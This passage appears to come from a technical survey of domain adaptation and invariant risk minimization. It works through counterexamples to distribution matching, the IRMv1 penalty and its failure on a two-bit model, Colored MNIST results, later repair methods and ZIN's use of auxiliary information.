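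With fixed features, knowledge of the task can support the assumption that λ is small. Email users mostly agree on what spam is, for example. This argument is much weaker when training also chooses Φ. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) points out that predictors built on Φ are a subset of all the predictors available. This restriction can lower the divergence but cannot lower λ. Training might therefore reduce the source error and the divergence, which can be estimated without target labels, while λ grows undetected. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2019) adds that an assumption about λ would have to cover every feature map that training might return, including maps that send target examples of one class onto source examples of the other.

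### A perfect match with reversed labels

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example with a single number x as input:

- In the source, x is uniform on (−1, 0), and the label is 1 if x > −1/2.
- In the target, x is uniform on (1, 2), and the label is 1 if x < 3/2.

On the raw input, the rule "label 1 if x lies between −1/2 and 3/2" makes no errors in either environment, so λ = 0. A feature map that adds 1 to every x ≤ 0 and subtracts 1 from every x > 0 makes the feature z uniform on (0, 1) in both environments, so any distance between the two feature distributions is zero.

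But the labels have come apart. In the source the label is 1 when z is above 1/2, and in the target it is 1 when z is below 1/2. A source input of −0.25 has label 1, a target input of 1.75 has label 0, and both have z = 0.75. At every z, any classifier is right in one environment and wrong in the other, so

ε_S(w∘Φ) + ε_T(w∘Φ) = 1 for every w.

The feature map has raised λ from 0 to 1, and a classifier with no source errors is wrong on every target example.

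Sending positive x to 2 − x instead of x − 1 repairs the map. The features are still uniform on (0, 1) in both environments, but now the label is 1 above 1/2 in both, so one classifier is perfect in both. Both maps allow zero source error and zero divergence, so the training objective is the same for both. The source labels and target inputs therefore do not identify the invariant feature map, in the sense of the previous section. IRM's condition distinguishes the two maps, but checking it requires labels from both environments. Under the first map, the average label at z = 0.75 is 1 in the source and 0 in the target, while under the second it is 1 in both.

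Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound whose last term, in place of λ, is the average gap between the source's and the target's probability of a positive label, taken over whichever environment gives the smaller average. Applied to the features, this term is 1 under the first map and 0 under the second. It is zero whenever Φ satisfies IRM's requirement on features with common support. Distribution matching therefore also needs the assumption behind IRM, but does not enforce it.

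### Different label frequencies

In the example above, half of the labels are positive in both environments. If the proportion of positive labels differs between environments, every map that matches the feature distributions perfectly has a problem, regardless of how it was trained. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves this for population groups, and the same argument applies to environments.

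Suppose positives make up 50% of the source and 90% of the target. If the features have identical distributions, a classifier predicts "positive" equally often in both, say with frequency q. Its error rate in an environment is at least the gap between q and the true share of positives there. Therefore

ε_S + ε_T ≥ |q − 0.5| + |q − 0.9| ≥ 0.4.

A classifier with no source errors has q = 0.5, so it errs on at least 40% of the target. Arjovsky and colleagues use the same frequencies and put the target accuracy at 20% or less, which does not follow. Half of the target predictions are positive, and only 10% of target examples are negative, so at least 40% of the target examples are correctly predicted positives. If the classifier also predicts all the negatives correctly, then all its positive predictions are correct and accuracy is 60%. Accuracy therefore lies between 40% and 60%, which is still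 poor if a classifier trained on the source with unmatched features would have transferred well.

An imperfect match weakens the bound without removing it. If no event has probabilities that differ by more than 0.1 between the two feature distributions, the positive prediction rates differ by at most 0.1, and the errors still sum to at least 0.3. Zhao and colleagues also have a bound for imperfect matches, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but for a perfect match at 50% and 90% it gives only about 0.07. They show that their bound still holds when the source and target have separate feature maps. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) gives a version for numerical labels. If predictions have the same distribution in both groups, the mean absolute errors sum to at least the Wasserstein distance between the label distributions. This distance is at least the difference in average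 label.

Zhao and colleagues ran domain-adversarial training on four source–target pairs drawn from three collections of digit images with different label frequencies. Target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept rising. This fits the theory, but the images also differed between collections, so the decline may have other causes.

### Overlap of support and lost information

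To isolate the effect of label frequencies, Johansson and colleagues used MNIST digits for both environments and gradually removed digit classes from the target. Every kind of target image still occurred in the source, so ordinary source training should have worked well, but domain-adversarial training did steadily worse as they removed more classes. By the argument above, if three of ten equally common digits are missing from the target and the feature distributions match perfectly, the source and target errors must sum to at least 0.3.

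They then kept the learned feature map and refitted only the classifier, using target labels. The refitted models did almost as well as models trained entirely on labelled target data. So the features had kept the information about the digits, and the failure came from reusing the source classifier. Here the shared-feature assumption roughly held in its weak form but not in its strong form.

Their explanation is that matching is a stricter condition than necessary. If the relation between input and label is the same everywhere, the source's support only needs to cover the target's. A digit may be ten times as common in one environment as in the other, provided the source contains enough examples to learn from. A distance between densities penalises this harmless difference. It can also fail to detect poor overlap, which is harmful. Johansson and colleagues construct a pair of distributions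 with poor overlap that are closer, by a standard distance, than a pair with full overlap.

Matching can also discard information. When Φ gives several inputs the same feature value, the average label at that value depends on how common each input is. Suppose Φ merges one input that always has label 1 with another that always has label 0. If the first makes up 90% of the merged group in the source and 10% in the target, the average label falls from 0.9 to 0.1, although neither input's label has changed. Covariate shift on the raw input has thus changed the relation between feature and label. The same happens in the two-interval example, where the feature no longer identifies which interval x came from.

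Johansson and colleagues therefore bound the target risk using three quantities: a reweighted source risk, a penalty for target features that are rare or absent in the source, and the extra loss in the target from information that Φ discards. Only the first two can be estimated without target labels. The third is zero if Φ is invertible, but an invertible map cannot improve the overlap, so bringing separate supports together requires discarding some information. That this information did not matter for the target remains an assumption.

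### Conditions under which matching works

Matching often helps in practice. Johansson and colleagues cite earlier results on a task where the source is plain MNIST and the target shows digits over random photographs, so the raw images hardly overlap. Training only on the source gave more than 55% accuracy, methods that also used unlabelled target images gave more than 80%, and training on target labels gave more than 95%. The counterexamples show that matching alone guarantees nothing, but guarantees may still be possible under further assumptions.

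*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) assumes generalised label shift, which means that some feature map Φ gives the same P(Φ(X)|Y) in source and target. The method reweights the source classes to the target's class frequencies and matches the target features to the reweighted source features. The weights can be computed without target labels. If the assumption holds and C is invertible, they equal C⁻¹μ, where C is the matrix of joint frequencies of predicted and true labels in the source and μ is the vector of prediction frequencies in the target.

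For the case of 50% and 90%, take a classifier that is right on 80% of each class. In the target it predicts "positive" 74% of the time, and the weights solve

0.4·w₊ + 0.1·w₋ = 0.74 and 0.1·w₊ + 0.4·w₋ = 0.26.

The solution is w₊ = 1.8 and w₋ = 0.2, which are the true ratios 0.9/0.5 and 0.1/0.5. Tachet des Combes and colleagues added such weights to three existing algorithms and improved all three, with the largest gains where label frequencies differed strongly. They also proved that under generalised label shift the source and target errors sum to at most twice the source error on the worst class.

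However, a reweighted match doesn't prove that the assumption holds. Proving that requires a clustering condition, under which the feature space splits into one region per class and each class stays in its own region in both environments. The two-interval example violates this condition because the classes swap regions. Yet the estimated weights there are both 1 and the match is perfect, so the available data would not reveal the violation.

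Wu and colleagues relax the matching requirement so that a feature value can be up to 1 + β times as dense in the target as in the source. When positives make up 50% of the source and 90% of the target, β = 0.8 is enough to permit a perfect classifier. Guaranteeing a low target error takes further conditions. Φ must be Lipschitz, meaning it stretches distances by at most a fixed factor. Different classes must lie apart in the input space, and regions of the same class must be connected from target to source. Under these conditions, Φ can't easily send part of a class to the wrong side of the decision boundary. The two intervals fail the connectedness condition because there is a gap between them.

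More varied data can replace some of these geometric assumptions. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (2026), which concerns translating examples from one domain to another, reviews earlier work by Shrestha and Fu that matches many conditional distributions instead of one overall distribution. A wrong map is less likely to preserve all of them. However, every example in both domains needs an annotation, such as an attribute, to identify its conditional distribution.

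*A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses several labelled sources and assumes that only a few parameters govern how the relevant conditional distributions change across the sources and the target, and that these changes are linearly independent. Under these and further assumptions on the latent variables, the target's joint distribution of features and labels is identifiable without target labels. The sources can show how the relation between features and label has varied, but the assumption that the target varies in the same few ways needs justification from outside the data.

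## Turning the assumption into a training objective

The IRM programme is a two-level problem, with a separate minimisation inside each constraint. Neural networks learn by many small gradient steps, and solving every inner problem again after each step would be expensive. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraints with a penalty and minimise

Σ [Rᵉ(w∘Φ) + λ·D(w, Φ, e)], summing over e in ℰ_train,

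where D measures how far w is from being the best classifier on Φ in environment e, and λ ≥ 0 sets the weight of the penalty. Gradient descent needs a D that changes smoothly with Φ and w. They arrive at one in several steps, starting with linear classifiers and squared loss.

### From a distance between classifiers to a gradient penalty

For a fixed feature map, least squares gives the best linear classifier in environment e:

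w_Φᵉ = E[Φ(Xᵉ)Φ(Xᵉ)ᵀ]⁻¹ E[Φ(Xᵉ)Yᵉ].

The obvious penalty is the squared distance ‖w − w_Φᵉ‖². It fails even in the three-variable model, where X₁ is a cause of the label and X₂ an effect. Take the features X₁ and cX₂ with the classifier w = (1, 0). This feature map is invariant only at c = 0, where the distance is zero. For any other c, the best classifier puts the weight 1/(σ² + 1) on X₁ and σ²/(c(σ² + 1)) on cX₂. At σ² = 10 the squared distance is then 0.83·(1 + 1/c²), which is 1.65 at c = 1, 83 at c = 0.1 and more than 8,000 at c = 0.01. The smaller c gets, the more the best classifier has to magnify the second feature, so the penalty explodes just before it drops to zero. Gradient descent on this penalty would raise c, away from the invariant map. (Arjovsky and colleagues write that the penalty approaches zero for large c. In this example it approaches 0.83, but the direction is wrong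 either way.)

The trouble comes from the matrix inverse. Without it, the best classifier is a solution of the normal equations, E[ΦΦᵀ]w = E[ΦY], and the penalty can measure how badly w violates them:

D_lin(w, Φ, e) = ‖E[Φ(Xᵉ)Φ(Xᵉ)ᵀ]w − E[Φ(Xᵉ)Yᵉ]‖².

In the example this equals c²σ⁴, or 100c² at σ² = 10, which falls smoothly to its minimum at c = 0. In general, D_lin is zero exactly when w is a best linear classifier on Φ.

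The penalty D_lin can still be reduced without changing the predictions. Multiplying every feature by γ and dividing w by γ multiplies D_lin by γ², so γ = 0.001 makes it a million times smaller. Arjovsky and colleagues prevent this by fixing w in advance. In principle, this does not restrict the possible predictors, because an invertible change of the features can turn any non-zero linear classifier into any other. Training then only has to find features for which the fixed w is best in every environment.

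The simplest choice is w = (1, 0, …, 0). Only the first feature then affects the prediction, so one feature is enough. Φ(x) becomes a single number, the prediction itself, and w becomes the number 1. With one feature, D_lin is (E[Φ²] − E[ΦY])². Up to a factor of 4, this is the square of the derivative of Rᵉ(w·Φ) with respect to w at w = 1. That derivative also exists for other losses, such as cross-entropy, which gives the final objective, IRMv1:

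minimise Σ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ·(d/dw Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)²] over Φ.

For a convex loss, the derivative is zero exactly when no rescaling of the prediction would lower the risk in that environment. The scalar relaxation of IRM requires the derivative to be zero in every training environment. IRMv1 equals ERM at λ = 0 and approaches the scalar relaxation as λ grows.

Each training step estimates the derivative from a small batch of examples. Squaring this noisy estimate gives a result that is too high on average, because the noise adds its variance. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the derivatives from two independent batches.

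### The orthogonality theorem

It may seem odd that a single feature can stand in for a whole feature map. For linear predictors f(x) = v·x, Arjovsky and colleagues justify it with a theorem. Suppose that the risks Rᵉ(v) are convex and differentiable. Then v can be written as w∘Φ, with a linear feature map Φ and a linear classifier w that is best on Φ in every environment, if and only if

v·∇Rᵉ(v) = 0 in every environment e.

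To prove this, suppose first that such a Φ and w exist. The predictors that linear classifiers can produce from Φ form a subspace containing v. Since v has the lowest risk in this subspace in every environment, the gradient at v is perpendicular to the subspace, and therefore to v. Conversely, suppose that v·∇Rᵉ(v) = 0 in every environment, and take the single feature Φ(x) = v·x. Linear classifiers on this feature can only produce multiples of v. The risk of the multiple wv has derivative v·∇Rᵉ(v) = 0 at w = 1, and because the risk is convex, no other multiple has lower risk.

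"Best" in this theorem means best among linear classifiers, which is a weaker test than the one in the definition of an invariant feature map.

Applied to the three-variable model, the theorem gives a quick answer. Under squared loss, the condition for a predictor f is E[f²] = E[fY]. For f = aX₁ + bX₂, the equations of the model give E[X₁²] = E[X₁X₂] = E[X₁Y] = σ², E[X₂²] = 2σ² + 1 and E[X₂Y] = 2σ², so the condition becomes

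σ²(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0.

At a single noise level, the solutions form an ellipse that includes the ordinary regression on both inputs. If the equation holds at both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, the bracket must be zero, so b² must also be zero, which leaves a² = a. The only solutions are the null predictor, with a = b = 0, and the causal predictor, with a = 1 and b = 0. The causal predictor has the lower total risk, so here the scalar relaxation selects the same predictor as IRM.

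The solutions are isolated points, so the objective is non-convex and the result of training depends on where it starts. With λ = 1 and predictors restricted to the form aX₁, the total risk falls steadily as a goes from 0 to 1, but the penalty, 2000·a²(1 − a)², rises steeply on both sides of the two solutions, a = 0 and a = 1. IRMv1 therefore has a second local minimum at about a = 0.015, and gradient descent that starts near zero stops there.

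Arjovsky and colleagues also considered whether a linear test of invariance is too weak. For example, the map that sends every input to zero incurs no penalty even when the average label is not zero. They expected the risk term to discard such predictors, but left open whether other non-invariant predictors could satisfy both terms.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRMv1 on larger versions of the three-variable model, with ten-dimensional causes and effects. Some versions added hidden common causes, and some scrambled the inputs with a rotation. With 1,000 samples from three training environments, IRMv1 estimated the weights more accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction in all eight versions.

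Their second test, Colored MNIST, has become the standard demonstration of IRM. It turns MNIST digits into a problem with two classes in three steps:

- The provisional label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
- The final label is the provisional label, flipped with probability 0.25.
- The image is red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, except that the colour is swapped with a probability that depends on the environment. This probability is 0.2 and 0.1 in the two training environments and 0.9 in the test environment.

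A perfect reader of digits would be right 75% of the time in every environment. A rule that looks only at the colour would be right 85% of the time in training, on average, and 10% of the time in the test environment. Arjovsky and colleagues trained small fully connected networks ten times with each method and report the average accuracies:

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
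| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from the digit alone | 75% | 75% |

ERM's accuracy was close to that of predicting from colour alone. IRMv1's accuracy was about 17 points lower than ERM's in training and about 50 points higher in the test environment, where it was six points below that of a network trained without colour. The average label for a given output also differed less between environments for IRMv1 than for ERM, although differences remained at extreme outputs.

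The 66.9% figure is favourable because the training settings for IRMv1 were chosen using accuracy in the test environment, as Kamath and colleagues point out. A method that matches the feature distributions within each class could in principle do equally well on Colored MNIST, as Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge, because the mix of digits and the label frequencies are the same in all three environments.

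### The two-bit counterexample

The two-bit model introduced earlier is Colored MNIST without the images. X₁ is the digit class and X₂ is the colour. X₁ differs from the label with probability α, and X₂ with probability β. Colored MNIST has α = 0.25, with β = 0.1 and 0.2 in training. For these values, Kamath and colleagues find that IRM and its scalar relaxation select the same predictor, 0.5·X₁.

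Another version of the example makes the digit more reliable, with α = 0.1, and sets β to 0.2 and 0.25 in the training environments and 0.9 in the test environment. The scalar relaxation selects a predictor that depends on the colour more than ERM's does, even though the digit is now the better guide in training too. The table gives the predictions for X₁ = 1, and the opposite inputs give the same predictions with the sign reversed. The loss is half the squared error.

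| Predictor | X₂ = 1 | X₂ = −1 | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.25 | Loss at β = 0.9 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.9375 | 0.4464 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Scalar relaxation | 0.9557 | 0.2943 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Null predictor | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Kamath and colleagues report a test loss of 0.28 for ERM, but the predictions in the table give 0.30. The ranking is the same with either figure.

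ERM, IRM and the scalar relaxation all predict the sign of X₁, so each classifies 90% of the examples correctly in every environment. The failure is in the size of the predictions, which reflects their confidence. In the test environment, the scalar relaxation makes very large predictions when digit and colour agree, even though the label is then equally likely to be 1 or −1. It makes small predictions when they disagree, even though the digit then almost always gives the correct label.

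To see why this predictor passes the gradient test, we can compare its two outputs for X₁ = 1 with the average labels:

| Input | Output | Average label at β = 0.2 | at β = 0.25 | at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ = 1, X₂ = 1 | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 | 0 |
| X₁ = 1, X₂ = −1 | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.500 | 0.976 |

In every environment, the first output is too high and the second is too low. Multiplying all predictions by a number below 1 would improve the first and worsen the second, and a number above 1 would do the opposite. The two effects cancel exactly in each environment, so no rescaling helps and the penalty is zero. An unrestricted classifier could correct each output separately. The correct value for the second output would be 0.385 in one training environment and 0.5 in the other, so no single classifier is best in both. IRM's original constraint therefore excludes this predictor.

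Kamath and colleagues prove that linear classifiers on any number of features allow exactly the same predictors as a single scalar classifier. Every predictor that satisfies IRM's original constraint also satisfies the relaxed one, but the reverse is false. The gap therefore comes from restricting the classifier to be linear, and adding features does not close it.

### More environments of the same kind

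More training environments would normally be the remedy when a wrong predictor passes the test, but here they do not remove it. Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors, supplied a short derivation that Kamath and colleagues include. Write a = 1 − 2α and b = 1 − 2β for the correlations of the two inputs with the label, and consider predictors of the form f = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂. The condition E[f²] = E[fY] becomes

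(w₁² + w₂² − a·w₁) + b·w₂(2a·w₁ − 1) = 0.

This is linear in b. If it holds for two different values of b, both terms must vanish, and then it holds for every b. Two environments therefore already impose all the constraints that any number of them could. In the three-variable model, the second of two such terms was b², which left no choice but to drop X₂. Here the second term is a product, so it also vanishes if w₁ = 1/(2a). The first term then gives

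w₂ = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4a²)).

For α = 0.1, the solutions are w₁ = 0.625 and w₂ = ±0.331, and the positive sign gives the predictor in the tables. The square root is real only if a² ≥ 1/2, and the solutions differ from the invariant predictor only if a² > 1/2. For a digit that predicts the label better than chance, this second condition means that α is below about 0.146. Colored MNIST has α = 0.25, so success on it could not have revealed the problem.

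Adding data from the test environment would not remove the extra solutions, since their penalty is also zero at β = 0.9. It could only change which solution has the lowest total risk. The extra solution has a loss of 0.25 − 0.165·b, while the invariant predictor has a constant loss of 0.18. The scalar relaxation therefore selects the extra solution when the average β of the training environments is below about 0.29, the invariant predictor when it is between 0.29 and 0.71, and the extra solution with the negative sign when it is above 0.71.

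Increasing the penalty weight λ makes IRMv1 rely more on the colour, with the colour's weight rising from ERM's 0.246 towards 0.331. Kamath and colleagues find the same failure with logistic loss instead of squared loss at α = 0.05 with training values β = 0.1 and 0.2, and similar failures for any α below about 0.077.

All of this assumes unlimited data and exact minimisation, so Kamath and colleagues also trained networks on coloured digits with the counterexample's probabilities. They ran each method 100 times with randomly drawn settings. On the original Colored MNIST, with squared loss, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. With the new probabilities, the two methods did about equally well, although the theory predicts that IRMv1 should do worse. IRMv1's disadvantage became more visible in a network that processes the digit and the colour in separate branches, most clearly when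 the roles were swapped so that colour was the invariant feature. The failure was generally harder to see with logistic loss. Kamath and colleagues conclude that practical training essentially reproduces the failure. Their experiments reproduce the loss of IRMv1's advantage well, but IRMv1 did worse than ERM only in some set-ups.

### Repairs to the objective

Several later methods change IRMv1's constraint or penalty. Whether a change removes the counterexample depends on whether the new criterion distinguishes the extra solution from the invariant predictor. The table compares four quantities for these two predictors in the training environments. The quantities are calculated from the two-bit model, with half the squared error as the loss.

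| Quantity (β = 0.2; β = 0.25) | Invariant predictor, 0.8·X₁ | Extra solution |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative under rescaling | 0; 0 | 0; 0 |
| Risk | 0.180; 0.180 | 0.151; 0.167 |
| E[f(X)Y] | 0.640; 0.640 | 0.698; 0.665 |
| Average squared derivative per example | 0.230; 0.230 | 0.091; 0.109 |

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) gives each environment its own classifier and uses the average of these classifiers for every prediction. The environments take turns adjusting their classifiers, each to lower the risk in its own environment. At a Nash equilibrium, no environment can lower its risk by changing its own classifier alone. If sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed, one environment can compensate for the others and move the average to any allowed classifier. At an equilibrium, the average must therefore already be the best classifier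 in every environment, so the equilibria are exactly the invariant predictors for the chosen class of classifiers.

This approach changes the method of solving IRM's constraint but not the constraint itself. The extra solutions therefore remain when the classifiers are linear, but disappear when the feature map is trainable and the classifiers are unrestricted, because IRM's original constraint then applies in full.

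Taking turns is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. In one version of the method, Φ returns the whole image unchanged. On coloured pictures of clothing, this version's training accuracy swung between about 88%, when its predictions followed the colour closely, and about 75%, when they hardly did. Ahuja and colleagues stopped training in the second state, using an accuracy threshold they chose by looking at the curve. The swings are unsurprising, because the best classifier on the whole image differs between the two environments, so an unrestricted class has no equilibrium. In their Colored MNIST runs, this version reached 59.9% in the test environment and IRMv1 reached 62.8%, but IRMv1's results varied much more from run to run. Those images had the original 25% of flipped labels, so the results are weak evidence about the counterexample.

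**Risk extrapolation.** Krueger and colleagues proposed this method in 2021. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) explain in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* that a risk is linear in the data distribution, so a weighted sum of the training risks is the risk on a weighted mixture of the environments. Risk extrapolation also allows negative weights, which represent environments beyond the range of the training data, and minimises the largest such sum. A simpler version adds the variance of the training risks to the objective. Both versions push the training risks towards equality.

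Requiring equal risks rules out the extra solution, whose risk changes with β. Among predictors of the form w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ with equal risk in both environments, the one with the lowest risk is 0.8·X₁, the right answer. But the same requirement fails in the three-variable model. The causal predictor has a risk of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, because the noise in the label differs. For aX₁ + bX₂, the part of the squared error that grows with σ² is σ²·[(a + b − 1)² + (b − 1)²], which is zero only for a = 0 and b = 1. The only predictor of this form with exactly equal risks is therefore X₂, which is an effect of the label. Requiring equal risks is sensible only if the label is equally noisy in every environment.

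*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya) traces the failure to the form of IRM's constraint. Under squared loss, the full constraint requires the average label given the output o to equal o, so this average is the same in every environment. After the restriction to rescaling, only E[oY] = E[o²] remains. Both sides depend on the environment and can change together, so the equation no longer keeps anything constant between environments. For the extra solution, both sides are 0.698 in one training environment and 0.665 in the other.

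Huh and Baidya's alternative reverses the roles of output and label. It requires the average output given the label, E[f(X)|Y], to be the same in every environment, and its practical version compares E[f(X)Y] between environments. In the two-bit model, E[f(X)Y] is a·w₁ + b·w₂, so requiring it to match in two environments forces w₂ to zero, and minimising the risk then gives 0.8·X₁. This removes the counterexample. With squared loss and a linear predictor, the problem is also convex, so every local minimum is global. On a small regression problem with one invariant and one spurious feature, most runs of gradient descent on IRMv1's objective missed the invariant solution, while runs on the new objective reached it from every starting point they tried.

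This approach requires a stronger assumption, that both the label distribution and the distribution of the invariant features are the same in every environment. The three-variable model violates this assumption, since E[f(X)Y] = σ²(a + 2b) is constant across environments only if a = −2b. This condition excludes the causal predictor, and the null predictor has the lowest risk of those that remain.

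Huh and Baidya compared their method with IRMv1 on a Colored MNIST variant where the digit predicts the label more reliably than in the original. They trained both with an optimiser designed for hard constraints, and measured a test risk of 0.29 for their method and 0.47 for IRMv1. The test accuracies were almost the same, at 90% and 91%, so comparing accuracies alone would have missed the difference, as in the two-bit model. When trained with an ordinary penalty instead, IRMv1 often collapsed to the null predictor.

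*Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization* (Wang, Lai and Zhong, 2025) builds on an earlier result that interprets IRMv1's penalty as a total variation, a measure of how much a function changes over its domain. It replaces the fixed λ with the output of a second neural network whose input is the feature map's parameters. Training adjusts this network to increase the penalty and the feature map to reduce the sum of risk and penalty. One variant also uses the absolute size of the gradient where IRMv1 uses its square.

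None of this affects the counterexample as long as the gradient is taken with respect to a scalar classifier at w = 1, because the extra solution's gradient is zero in every environment and stays zero under any multiplier. The method may still help for other reasons, such as a better balance between risk and penalty. For recognising smiles in photographs where smiling correlates with gender, Wang and colleagues report an average test accuracy of 79.5%, compared with 76.3% for IRMv1. For predicting house prices, with training houses built before 1950 and test houses built after, the mean squared error fell from 0.46 to 0.34.

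**Distribution extrapolation.** Yoshida and Slavakis address a different weakness, which is that IRMv1 gives little penalty to a predictor that fits all the training environments well, even if it uses spurious features. They prove that if the total training risk is at most δ, the squared derivative in the penalty is at most 2Lδ, where L limits how fast the derivative changes with w. To strengthen the penalty, they extrapolate it to unseen environments, as risk extrapolation does with risks. The squared derivative of a risk is not linear in the data distribution, so they square each example's derivative before averaging. They then either take the largest weighted sum over the environments, with negative weights allowed, or add the variance between environments.

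The last row of the table shows why this does not reliably remove the counterexample. The new penalty is positive even for the invariant predictor, because individual labels are noisy. For the extra solution, it is less than half as large. But the extra solution's penalty differs between environments, so strong enough extrapolation would penalise it more than the invariant predictor. In the version with weighted sums, this requires the smallest allowed weight to be below about −6.5.

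The method does better than IRMv1 on the problem that motivated it. In a linear model with two similar training environments, the version with weighted sums cut the error on the causal weights from 0.80 to 0.22. On Colored MNIST, the variance version raised test accuracy from 64.7% to 68.1%. Averaged over four image datasets, the variance version gained about one percentage point, while the version with weighted sums did slightly worse than IRMv1. Yoshida and Slavakis attribute the worse result to the maximum in that version's penalty, which can switch abruptly from one environment to another during training and make a large network hard to optimise.

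## Why the feature map is harder to learn than the classifier

Suppose we already have an invariant feature map Φ with d features, and the average label is a linear function of them. Fitting the classifier w is then ordinary regression. The squared loss is convex in w, so there are no false minima, and the normal equations give the answer in one step. Pooling the environments does no harm, because the same w is best in all of them. With n examples from each of E environments, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, put the error in the weights of pooled least squares at the order of

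√(d / (n·E)),

provided that the features are not collinear and have light-tailed distributions. Four times as much data halves this error. In the three-variable model, where X₁ causes the label and X₂ is an effect of it, 1,000 examples from each of the environments with noise variances 10 and 20 determine the weight on X₁ with a standard error of about 0.024. The fitted classifier then carries over to the target, as long as the source covers the target's feature values.

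More data does not help to choose Φ in the way it helps to fit the classifier. In the three-variable model, a learner that compares only training accuracy selects X₂ over X₁, and adding examples makes it select X₂ more reliably.

### Two processes behind the same pooled data

We saw earlier that pooling photographs from two countries can make an unstable background look stable. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives a sharper example in which two features swap roles. Two binary features, X₁ and X₂, each agree with a binary label some of the time, and they are independent of each other given the label. The table shows how often each feature agrees with the label under two processes.

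| Process | X₁ agrees (environment 1; 2) | X₂ agrees (environment 1; 2) | Pooled agreement (X₁; X₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ causes the label, X₂ is an effect | 75%; 75% | 80%; 90% | 75%; 85% |
| X₂ causes the label, X₁ is an effect | 80%; 70% | 85%; 85% | 75%; 85% |

If we pool the two environments in equal parts, both processes give the same joint distribution. Both features agree with the label in 63.75% of cases, only X₁ does in 11.25%, only X₂ does in 21.25%, and neither does in 3.75%. A learner given only the pooled data must return the same predictor for both processes, although the invariant feature is X₁ in one and X₂ in the other. With environment labels, the two processes are easy to tell apart.

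Lin and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They define the invariant features as the direct causes of the label. Under a mild condition on the spurious features, they show that for any pooled distribution there is another causal process that generates the same distribution but has different invariant features, including some that were spurious under the original process. The underlying difficulty is that we can factor a joint distribution in more than one order:

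P(X₁)·P(Y|X₁)·P(X₂|X₁,Y) = P(X₂)·P(Y|X₂)·P(X₁|X₂,Y).

Each side describes a process that could have produced the data, and the label has a different cause in each. The theorem is about the exact distribution, so even unlimited data would not help tell the two processes apart.

Some methods nevertheless try to find invariant features without environment labels. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) first trains a model with ERM, then uses that model to split the data into artificial environments, and finally looks for features that are invariant across them. Learning from failures (LfF) gives more weight to examples that a biased model gets wrong. Lin and colleagues tested both on Colored MNIST and on a variant that follows the second process in the table, so that the colour is the invariant feature and the digit is spurious. These are the accuracies in the test environment,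 where the spurious feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time:

| Method | Environment labels? | Digit is invariant | Colour is invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| LfF | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM on the invariant feature alone | no | 72.1% | 85.0% |

EIIL matched IRM on the original task but failed badly on the variant. It works if the first ERM model relies on the spurious feature. Colour is the stronger cue in training in both tasks, so EIIL discards it, which is right in the original task and wrong in the variant. ERM has the opposite bias and relies on colour. The pooled data don't contain the information either method would need to distinguish the two tasks.

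### What auxiliary information restores

A full set of environment labels is not always necessary. Lin and colleagues assume that each example comes with some extra information Z, such as the time or place of a photograph. Their method, ZIN, learns a function of Z that divides the examples among K environments, and adds to the training risk the penalty

λ · Σ [R_k(w∘Φ) − min over w_k of R_k(w_k∘Φ)], summing over the K environments.

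Here R_k is the loss summed over the examples in environment k and divided by the total number of examples. Each term measures how much the loss in environment k would fall if that environment had its own classifier. The division of the data maximises the penalty, while Φ and w minimise the whole objective. A feature therefore incurs no penalty only if its relation to the label is the same under every division that Z allows.

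For the task of selecting invariant features from a list, the method finds the right set if Z meets two conditions, together with some assumptions about the features and a suitable λ:

- Given the invariant features, no division based on Z adds information about the label.
- For every spurious feature, some division based on Z changes its relation to the label.

Lin and colleagues also show that both conditions are necessary for their method. If the first fails, the method drops some invariant features, and if the second fails, it keeps some spurious ones. The first condition rules out using the label to divide the data. If one environment contained all the cows and another all the camels, a separate classifier for each would be perfect without using the picture, so the method would penalise even the animal's shape. The same problem arises if the method can assign every example to an environment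 individually, as EIIL does.

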